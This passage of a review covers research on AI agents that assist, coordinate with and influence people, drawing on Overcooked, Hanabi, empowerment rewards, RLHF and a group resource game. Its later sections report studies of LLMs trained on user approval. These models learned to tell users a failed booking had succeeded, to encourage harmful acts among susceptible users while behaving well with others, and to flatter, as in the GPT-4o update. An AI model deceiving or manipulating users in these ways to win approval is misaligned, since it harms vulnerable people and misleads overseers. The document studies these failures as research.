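A correct change earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, so they recorded five people in 18 building sessions, with an experienced player as the assistant in half of the sessions. A model trained to imitate these people predicted their actions well but finished 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Builders trained by reinforcement learning alone finished almost everything in that time but predicted people's actions very badly. The piKL method, which anchors a search to the imitation model, finished 75% and predicted people's actions nearly as well as that model did. Training with it also produced the best assistants, so the researchers used it as the simulated person.

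Training the assistant was harder. With an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, most of its early blocks were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. From the history h, a neural network estimates which actions are promising, how much reward will follow, what the person will do next, and which type of block belongs in each position. A tree search then simulates possible continuations. It can't calculate the true reward without the blueprint, so it uses the average over the network's guesses:

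Σ_θ p̂(θ | h) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

A block with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, while one with a 40% chance is worth −0.2. The assistant can therefore dig the foundations early, when it knows little about the house, and leave the decorations until it has seen more.

With a cloned builder, the best version of the ordinary algorithm built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicts what the builder will do next and acts when it is confident, like a code-completion tool. The other received further training to imitate the experienced human assistant. The table shows average results with the piKL builder.

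| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had trained with the same simulated person, which gave it an advantage, but it also helped real people. Sixteen participants each built a house once for practice and then four more times, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05). They rated the imitating assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When they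 broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, since the assistant trained that way learned from only about nine sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, because raters would struggle to judge a single step left or right.

The main objection to assistance games is that designers have to specify the possible goals and how people pursue them. Here the goals came from a dataset of houses. Each participant had a blueprint that never changed, but someone designing their own house may not know what they want until they see part of it.

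### Rewarding the agent for what the person gains

Gao and colleagues studied Honor of Kings, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. The team's goal is known, but the players also have goals of their own. The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high individual rating, called the MVP score, received more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlights and collect more resources.

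A simple way to serve these goals is to add them to the agent's objective:

task return + α · human return.

During training, one agent received credit for a simulated human player's successes even when it had contributed nothing to them. It followed the player around for entire games, and its team won far less often.

To correct this, Gao and colleagues subtract what the person would have achieved anyway. They first train a network to estimate V₀(s), the human return to expect from situation s when the person plays with the original agent. The human gain from an action a is then

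Δ(s, a) = average human return after taking a in s − V₀(s).

If the person would have earned 6 points with the original agent and earns 8 with the new one, the gain is 2. If the person earns 6 either way, the gain is 0. The baseline is a game with an ordinary teammate, so the method does not measure how the person would do without any help.

When the gain is positive, training changes the probability of an action in proportion to

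A(s, a) + α · (Δ(s, a) − Δ̄(s)),

where A(s, a) measures how much the action improves the task return and Δ̄(s) is the average positive gain in that situation. Other actions get no human bonus. The researchers set α to 2 and used agent-only teams in half of the training games, so that the agent would not forget how to win.

In the test with people, four agents and one participant played against a fixed team of artificial players. The participants were 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%, and they did not know which type of agent they were playing with. The table gives average results per match.

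| Participants | Agent | Matches won | MVP score | Highlights | Participation rate | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Original | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.30 |
| Top 1% | Human gain | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 6.28 |
| Top 30% | Original | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 4.98 |
| Top 30% | Human gain | 30% | 9.10 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 5.80 |

The weaker players earned a higher MVP score with the new agent than the stronger players did with the original one. Participants also rated the new agent higher, both overall and for the gaming experience, although they won less often with it. Each person played 20 matches. If they split these equally between the agents, each win rate comes from 150 games, so drops of four or five points could be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so the new agent probably makes winning a little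 less likely.

The value of that exchange depends on the player. The agent pursued the same four goals for everybody, and a person who cares mostly about winning would be worse off. Gao and colleagues suggest a switch that lets the agent help with personal goals only when the team is doing well enough. The designers or the player would still have to decide what counts as well enough.

### Rewards learned from people's judgements

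For many requests, nobody can write a rule for scoring the agent's response. "Set a cup down near you", for example, doesn't specify which cup or how near. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked on such requests in the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player gives instructions or asks questions and another responds. The agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) learned by imitating people, and the team postponed learning from rewards until later work.

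*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) took up that step. Chatbot raters usually compare two replies to the same message, but two five-minute visits to the Playhouse may involve different rooms, objects and requests. The team therefore asked raters to compare moments within one recording by marking each point where the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake. Raters made about 14 marks per recording and 5.1 million in total.

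From these marks, a neural network learned to estimate U(xₜ), the value of everything that has happened up to time t. For two moments t and t′, the model's probability that a rater prefers t′ is

σ(U(xₜ′) − U(xₜ)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A mark of progress between the two moments teaches the network to give the later one a higher value, and a mark of error teaches it the opposite. The agent's reward at each step is the change in value, U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ). Over a whole episode, these changes add up to the final value minus the initial one. If an agent drops a cup, picks it up again and the estimated value returns to where it was, it has gained nothing. A permanent bonus for every plate picked up in Overcooked would not have this protection.

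The agent first learned by imitation, then practised with recorded instructions. The recorded person could not answer questions or react to what the agent did, so this was poor practice for conversation. Even so, when people gave the finished agent new instructions live, they judged 89% of the interactions successful. The paper reports this as both 92% and 93% of the human success rate. The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone, and finished sooner.

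The team also trained agents with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on requests taken from real interactions. These precise rewards were less useful than an approximate model of human judgement because they covered only a small part of what people asked for.

The researchers then repeated the process for one kind of request, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent on people's judgements, collected 66,000 more episodes with that agent and trained again. Each round improved the agent, and the second version scored higher than people did on the team's tower test. Cursor's later training of Composer follows a similar cycle, with users in place of paid raters.

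The DeepMind team mainly worried that raters notice immediate progress more easily than distant consequences, so an agent may avoid an action that usually looks like a mistake even when it is the only way to reach the goal. Rewarding an agent for approval can also encourage it to manipulate the people judging it, whether they are raters or Cursor's users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot users lose control over their own decisions, suggests training on long-term outcomes for users instead of their immediate satisfaction. This would address both concerns, but companies would have to wait much longer for each reward.

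### Rewarding the agent for what the person can do

Another proposal avoids both guessing the goal and asking for ratings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, reward the agent for increasing the person's ability to affect the world, which they call human empowerment:

reward = ordinary reward + c · E(s).

The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the empowerment term. E(s) is the largest possible mutual information between the person's next actions and the state they lead to. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a predictable world, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. If a person can reach two rooms, opening a door to a third raises E(s) from log 2 to log 3, but opening another door to a room they can already reach leaves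 it unchanged.

Du and colleagues compared this with guessing the person's goal. In a simple grid, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The table shows how often the person reached their goal.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
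| Guesses between two wrong goals | 92% | 55% |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90% | 50% |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Guessing the person's goal failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. An assistant that increases empowerment would move the block away, but it was slower because it didn't head for any particular goal. Successful trips from the centre took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.6 for the assistant that chose between two goals, one of which was correct. Guessing is therefore better when the possible goals are few and known.

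Du and colleagues also tested an approximation that takes less computation, with people steering a simulated spacecraft to a landing site. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and people landed successfully more often.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made the idea practical in larger environments, including Overcooked. Its measure, effective empowerment, is based on what the person tends to do instead of everything they could do. The paper proves that increasing it guarantees the person a certain average reward if the agent looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their goals are spread evenly over all the states. The last assumption is unrealistic in a kitchen, where people want some outcomes, such as finished soup, much more often than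 others.

### Empowerment for a coding assistant

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies effective empowerment to code completion. The next words of routine code are easy to predict, so typing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

The method, Empower, takes an existing program, picks a random point in it, and trains the assistant to write the longest continuation for which

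−log π̂(continuation | program so far) < η.

Here π̂ is a language model's probability for the text, and η sets how predictable the text has to be. Suppose the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.84, and all four have 0.25. If the text must have a probability of at least 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. This training needs no ratings or record of accepted suggestions. In the experiments, a language model wrote the training examples, so the training did not need human programs either.

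Eighteen people worked on programming puzzles for 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model, which was limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Untrained, short suggestions | Empower |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 333 | 208 |
| Average length in characters | 82.2 | 43.6 |
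| Suggestions accepted | 6.18% | 8.08% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 12.9 | 9.6 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = .015). The study's figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so the benefit was again fewer unwanted interruptions, as with Cursor's Tab model. The study does not show that empowerment caused the preference, because participants did not try the other trained assistants that Ellis and colleagues had tested in simulation. Any training that taught the model to be brief and to stop when uncertain might have pleased people as much.

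Predictability is also an imperfect sign of what matters to a programmer. A variable's name may be hard to predict but unimportant, while a common security mistake may be very easy to predict. Ellis and colleagues tested only short competition problems, where such mistakes matter less than in a real product.

### When more options do not help

Extra options increase empowerment even when the person does not need or want them. For example, someone who has already chosen a train does not need five alternatives, and someone trying to stop smoking may want fewer cigarettes within reach. Effective empowerment cannot exceed the uncertainty about the person's next action, so it is zero in any situation where the person always does the same thing, even if that action is what they want.

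Options can also come at other people's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work. They measure the loss to a bystander as

J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode. The reference can be an assistant that acts at random. A positive result means that the trained assistant has reduced the bystander's influence.

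The researchers generated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. Between 27% and 96% of the grids produced a loss for the bystander, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same grid, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. However, the users and bystanders were programs with fixed behaviour, and a real bystander might complain or move the box back.

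*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent for the power of everyone affected, combined fairly across people and over time. The calculation starts from a given model of how people behave, including what they expect of the agent and of one another. The agent therefore doesn't need to guess each person's goal, but it still has to predict what people will do.

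## People who adapt and people who can be influenced

Predicting what people will do is harder when they change in response to the agent. A fixed model of a human cook plays its hundredth game with an agent the same way it played its first, whereas a person has by then learned where the agent tends to walk. Training with such a model ignores this learning, and also ignores that the agent can change how a person behaves in ways that help or harm them.

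### What a fixed model leaves out

A clone chooses each action from the current situation alone, so it cannot react to what its partner did earlier. Carroll and colleagues accepted this limit because training is simpler with a partner that never changes. They point out that an agent trained with a clone therefore cannot learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt.

The corridor example shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that 80% of people start on the right, but each person then moves to the side the agent used at the last meeting. The table gives average success over ten meetings with people who never change sides and with people who copy the agent.

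| Agent | People who keep to one side | People who copy the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, side settled by chance | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Always keeps right | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Starts right, then copies | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Starts right, changes sides after two collisions | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The self-play agent's score rises from 0.50 to 0.95 even though the agent has learned nothing, because the person does all the adjusting. Carroll and colleagues noticed people adjusting to their self-play agent in much the same way, so one cannot tell from a team's score which partner adapted.

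The agent that copies people drops from 0.98 to 0.80, because when it and the person start on different sides, both keep switching. Agents learn to copy when they train with partners that never change, such as those in Fictitious Co-Play. The agent in the last row gives the person one chance to move before it changes sides. It does well with both groups, but training rewards this waiting only if some of the training partners adapt.

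### How much people learn from working with AI

The broadest recent evidence on human learning comes from studies of people who receive advice from an AI system, not from games. A 2024 review of 74 studies found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answers.

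The table shows how far human-AI teams were above or below the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Those in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

When the AI explained its advice, feedback was associated with a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations, though the 95% credible interval runs from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because explanations can persuade people to follow bad advice unless they can find out how often the advice is right. But no study compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the reanalysis, adds that it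 is unclear whether the findings apply to language models.

More practice does not always help. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert controlled a teammate presented as an AI. Teams with this teammate did worse than teams known to be all human, and additional sessions did not significantly improve either kind of team (p = .06 and p = .08). The samples may have been too small to detect a real improvement.

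### Working out what kind of partner it is

If people change, the agent needs a memory of how they have behaved. Carroll and colleagues suggested giving the human model a memory, explicitly modelling how people learn, or training several human models and letting the agent pick the one that best fits the current partner.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* develops the last idea. A generative model learns to describe partners by their strategies, and the agent learns a response to each strategy. During a game, the agent estimates which type of teammate it has and adjusts. In the related *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a version of the agent with a static belief was so committed to the first partner's strategy that it never adjusted when the partner changed.

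For example, suppose a partner is either an onion cook or a tomato cook, and nine out of ten actions fit the partner's type. After 20 actions typical of an onion cook, the odds in favour of that type are 9²⁰ to 1, and it takes 20 tomato-like actions to bring them back to even. If the agent instead assumes a 1% chance at every step that the partner has changed, two tomato-like actions bring the odds to about even, and a third raises the probability of a tomato cook to 90%. The drawback is that a single uncharacteristic action shifts the agent's belief more, raising the probability of a tomato cook from about 0.1% to 9%.

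An agent can also learn to adapt without assigning its partner to a type. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts to its partner from the history of their play. Thirty-six people played Coordination Ring with it, an agent cloned from human play, and agents trained with the HSP and MEP populations. Half of them chose CooT as their favourite partner, twice the share expected by chance among four agents. Many said its coordination improved as they played, although some of that improvement may have come from the players getting better themselves.

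Training two learning agents together exposes each to a partner that adapts, but it also brings back private conventions. *NestRL* (2026) found that agents trained together could fail with partners from other training runs, even when agent and partner had settled on the same recipe. Its method trains agents for mutual adaptation in nested stages, and their success fell much less when they were paired with unfamiliar partners.

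### Learning together with a real person

An agent doesn't need a model of human behavior if it learns while playing with the person it will work with. Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a robot arm that holds a tray with a ball, two walls and a hole. The person tilts the tray along one axis and the agent tilts it along the other, so neither can get the ball into the hole alone. The agent earns 10 points when the ball reaches the hole and loses 1 for every 0.2 seconds without success.

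Seven people each played 80 trials of up to 40 seconds, starting with an agent that had trained for about 15 minutes with an expert. The agent updated its policy after every trial. The researchers then froze the agents and tested each person with their own agent and four that other people had trained.

Three participants did consistently well with their own agent and much worse with one of the other agents. Another three did better with that agent than with their own. Learning together therefore gave only some people an agent that suited them. In an earlier pilot with ten people, half did about as well with their agent as with a human expert. The rest had reached the hole at most once early in training, so their agents had almost no successes to learn from.

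No group practised with an agent that never changed, so the experiment cannot separate the agent's learning from the person's. The task was also simple enough to learn in under an hour, whereas Overcooked agents usually need millions of steps.

### Steering people towards a better strategy

If people respond to what an agent does, the agent can earn more by changing their behaviour. Let z stand for the person's current strategy, such as always fetching onions. A fixed model keeps z the same whatever the agent does. A more realistic model includes

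P(z′ | s, a, z),

the probability that the person moves to strategy z′ after the agent does a in situation s. Suppose a soup made only of tomatoes is worth 40 points and any other soup 20. If a person would serve ten onion soups, the total is 200. If the agent gives up the time for two soups to block the way to the onions, and the person then makes eight tomato soups, the total is 320. With a clone that never gives up on onions, the agent would have to keep blocking for the whole game.

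Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this using only recorded games between people. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action from recordings, without a simulator or further play. The agent cannot try out an action, so it may greatly overestimate one that nobody took. The researchers' method guards against this by minimising

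(error in predicting later reward)² + α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)].

The second term lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the recordings.

The agent can still discover strategies that no one used by combining parts of different games. In one recording, a player puts a plate on a counter. In another, a player sees a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. From the second game, the agent learns that having a plate near the partner has a high value, and the learning algorithm passes this value back to the act of putting one there.

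In the first experiment, the recordings consisted of 20 ordinary games and 5 in which one player had a secret side task. The researchers then changed the rewards. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the human delivered it, and in another, it counted double if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with the agents, for 30 games per method in each kitchen. The offline agent scored higher than a clone of the recorded players, a clone trained on the ten best games, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. In one game, it left a plate beside a person who was carrying an onion, and the person dropped the onion and served the soup. No player in the recordings had prompted a partner this way.

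The second experiment added a network that infers the person's strategy from their recent moves. The agent learned to block the way to the onions only while the person seemed to be heading there. It outscored agents without this network, including one that received the same history of play.

To check whether people had changed their behavior, Hong and colleagues paired each agent with a program that always picks up onions. The agents scored about the same with this partner, so the best agent's advantage with people did not come just from cooking better. They also report that teams scored far more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the pots start empty and any team scores little until the first soup is ready. The study shows that an agent can learn from recordings to steer people, but with only ten participants, it gives little idea of how often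 this would work.

### Keeping a group cooperating

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested influence on a much larger scale, with 4,952 participants in all. Four players share a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, a manager divides some or all of the pool among them, and each player decides how much to return and how much to keep. Returned units grow by 40%:

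new pool = min(200, old pool − units handed out + 1.4 · units returned).

If the players receive all 200 units, they have to return 143 to refill the pool, which leaves 57 to keep. Over 40 rounds, that adds up to about 2,290. If they keep everything in the first round, they get 200 and the game ends. But each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything and letting the others refill the pool.

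The simplest managers follow the rule

share of player i = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ / Σc,

where R is the pool and cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round. With w = 1, everyone gets the same amount, so freeloading has no personal cost. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what players returned, and anyone who returns nothing gets nothing ever again.

The researchers recorded several hundred games with various values of w and trained neural networks with memory to imitate the players. Unlike a cloned cook, these simulated players can respond to how the manager has treated them. A reinforcement learning agent then practised as the manager, and its reward was the total amount that players kept. In the first experiment, the researchers compared the agent with the simple rules using 160 new groups, 40 for each manager. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between the players' earnings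 and is 0 when all earn the same.

| Manager | Pool lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional shares (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained agent | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

The paper gives the agent's 55% as a share of the games that lasted, but that would be 14.3 games. The table therefore treats it as a share of all 40 games, which gives exactly 22. Players kept about 150% more with the agent than with proportional shares, the best of the simple rules. Inequality was low under equal and mixed shares mainly because everyone earned little.

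The agent usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues turned this last habit into a rule that people can understand, by letting w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²².

When the pool holds 200 units, shares are equal. At 190 units w is 0.32, and at 180 it is 0.10, so the rule is nearly proportional until the pool is almost full. In a second experiment, this rule and the agent both beat proportional shares, with no significant difference between them.

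The researchers then retrained the simulated players and the agent using data from 453 more groups. The new agent earned players slightly more than the simple rule (p < .05), but with more inequality, and players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison favours the rule, because players had read how the rule worked, but only that the agent aimed to earn everyone as much money as possible.

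Human learning helped in this case, as groups that played three games in a row kept more in the third game than in the first with the new agent, but less with proportional shares. An imitation of people was good enough to train the agent because each player made only one numerical choice per round and the imitation was based on far more data than the 16 or so games used to train the cloned cook. The participants all came from Britain and the United States, and real resources rarely follow rules as simple as the game's.

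### Learning to deceive susceptible users

Koster's agent earned its reward from the money players took home, but an agent rewarded for people's approval can influence them in much worse ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and rarely behaved badly at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of this training.

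When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political opinions. If a user was unsure about trying something harmful, the model left out the dangers, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings later.

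In these tests, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made most users in the therapy conversations reward good advice, and only 2% reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. To see why so few are enough, suppose a harmful reply gains u points of approval from a susceptible user and loses v from anyone else, and let g be the susceptible share. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful replies pay only when

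g · u > (1 − g) · v.

With u = v, this requires more than half of all users to be susceptible. If the model can recognise susceptible users, giving them harmful replies increases its reward, however few of these users there are. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces this targeting and contrasts it with training that hides the type of user, as is usual for models trained to be empathetic. In theory, a model trained without this information adapts to the average user, so people who would have welcomed honest criticism may also get more validation.

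The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were poor at finding the problem even without the added examples. When 2% of users were susceptible, training did not change the model's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

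All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose which replies those users would reward. They marked the susceptible users by describing them as gullible or dependent, although they report that other differences also work as markers. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common such users are.

### The GPT-4o update

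On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The user trial could not easily have revealed the problem, because it measured users' approval, which was also part of the reward.

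This is better evidence than a simulation provides that approval can mislead training at scale. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed or that the model targeted susceptible users.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people come to regret. But Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training for long-term outcomes improves, since an agent could then benefit from changing what people will want later. Their own attempts to train on conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to test this.

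The problem persists. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* cites a 2026 study in which training models to be warmer made them agree more with false statements in emotional conversations. The dispute has also reached the courts, though the claims there are still allegations. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports on a case brought by one user's parents that will put chatbot sycophancy before a jury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed coordinated lawsuits against the company in October. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes these lawsuits as challenging how ChatGPT earns trust and responds to vulnerable people.

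### Where influence becomes manipulation

Hong and colleagues warn that the methods that coach a person towards a better strategy can also push them towards a wrong goal. Assistance games usually treat the person's goal as fixed, so they do not determine which influence is acceptable. Recent proposals define acceptable influence in different ways.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. Under this definition, the agent that blocks the onions is manipulating a person who doesn't know about the tomato bonus, even though both gain. The definition also suggests a better option, since an agent that could tell the person about the bonus wouldn't need to block anything.

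*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) classifies influence as manipulation if it exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose in a way that undermines free choice, and treats persuading someone with good reasons as acceptable. The assistant that asks about the weather in New York is a hard case. Bad weather can be a good reason to stay at home, and a friend might ask the same question. But the assistant asks because training rewarded it for avoiding a failed booking, and it doesn't tell the user this. The paper's criterion gives the right result here, but only someone who knows about the failure or the training can apply it correctly, and the user knows about neither.

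*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) uses the word "manipulation" more broadly and accepts influence that serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Koster's trained manager serves the group's goals, since players wanted to earn money, but it less clearly serves those of a player it has just cut off. It is only partly transparent, because players in the later experiments knew its aim but not its method. They could refuse to return anything, but they could not choose another manager. The simple rule is more transparent, but the third experiment suggests a trade-off, since players kept slightly less money under it. They also shared the money more equally and said they would rather play under that rule again.

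## How agents are tested with people

Which agent works better with people depends on the measure, as Koster's comparison of the trained manager and the simple rule showed. The result also depends on the test partner. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually test an agent with cheaper partners first, and some never test it with people.

### From copies to strangers

The easiest partner to test an agent with is a copy of itself. A low self-play score shows that the agent hasn't learned the task, but self-play doesn't measure how well it works with new partners. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to check whether they have learned compatible habits. Chirra and colleagues call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with new partners.

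Pairing agents from separate training runs isn't a sufficient test, as the corridor example shows. Suppose a quirk of the training program makes every run settle on the left. Agents from separate runs then always pass each other and score 1, but they score 0.2 with people, because 80% of people keep right. Jha and colleagues raise the same possibility in Overcooked, where every run might learn to walk clockwise, so they also paired agents trained by different methods.

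The claim that a high cross-play score is necessary rests on Hu and colleagues' argument that agents that fail with others trained the same way will probably fail with people. This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. The corridor agent that guesses a side and then copies its partner does very well with people with fixed habits, but its cross-play score is only 0.5 because two such agents that start on different sides never match. A low cross-play score is therefore a stronger objection to a method meant to work with any stranger than to an agent trained specifically for people.

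An agent's ranking can also depend on its partner. The table compares two kinds of Hanabi agent. The first three rows come from *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from Dizdarević and colleagues.

| Partner | Other-Play | Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Own copy | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Agent from another run of the same method | 23.0 | 23.9 |
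| Programs made by other methods | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Human proxies | 13.9 | 21.0 |

Other-Play scores higher than Off-Belief Learning with unfamiliar programs but far lower with proxies of human players. The score with unfamiliar programs depends on which programs the researchers collect, and this collection included several that were closely related to the Other-Play agent. Chirra and colleagues similarly object to such tests because a varied set of unfamiliar partners may not resemble the partners an agent will actually meet.

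Comparing teams of agents with teams of people also doesn't show whether the agents can cooperate with people. In the cooperative card game Yokai, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate runs averaged 6.9 points together, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Nobody has tested the programs with a human partner.

### A shared set of human proxies

A human proxy is closer to the real partner, but its quality depends on the data and method used to make it. Earlier Hanabi researchers kept their proxies and data private, so others could not repeat their tests. Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) to give everyone the same test. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live and used them to make four proxies, two for each number of players.

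Each proxy began as a behaviour-cloned network with a memory of the game so far. Pairs of two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones did so in 76% and 66%. The researchers therefore continued training with self-play anchored to the clones, which reduced zero scores to at most 0.34% of games.

To check whether the proxies still played like people, the researchers paired them with the original clones. The teams often reached high scores, which suggests that the conventions survived. The two-player proxies each predicted 63% of human moves in games withheld from training, 3 and 8 percentage points fewer than the clones. In three-player games, the proxies predicted 43% and 44%. The researchers also compared general habits, such as how often players gave a hint when one was available. In two-player games, people did so 47% of the time, and the proxies 45%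 and 48%.

Averages like these can match even if the individual moves differ. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be to have people play with the proxies, which they left to future work. The proxies also represent a narrow group. The players on the website follow the published H-group conventions, and in the part of the data that the researchers released, no two-player team scored below 13 and the average was 23.4. Results with a proxy trained on such games are weak evidence of how an agent would do with a beginner.

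The rules of the challenge make it hard to tune an agent to the test. The proxies stay on the researchers' server. Each team must register its experiment in advance and then gets a single run of 1,000 games. However, the small public dataset comes from the same community as the proxies' training data, so methods that use it have an advantage they would not have with other players.

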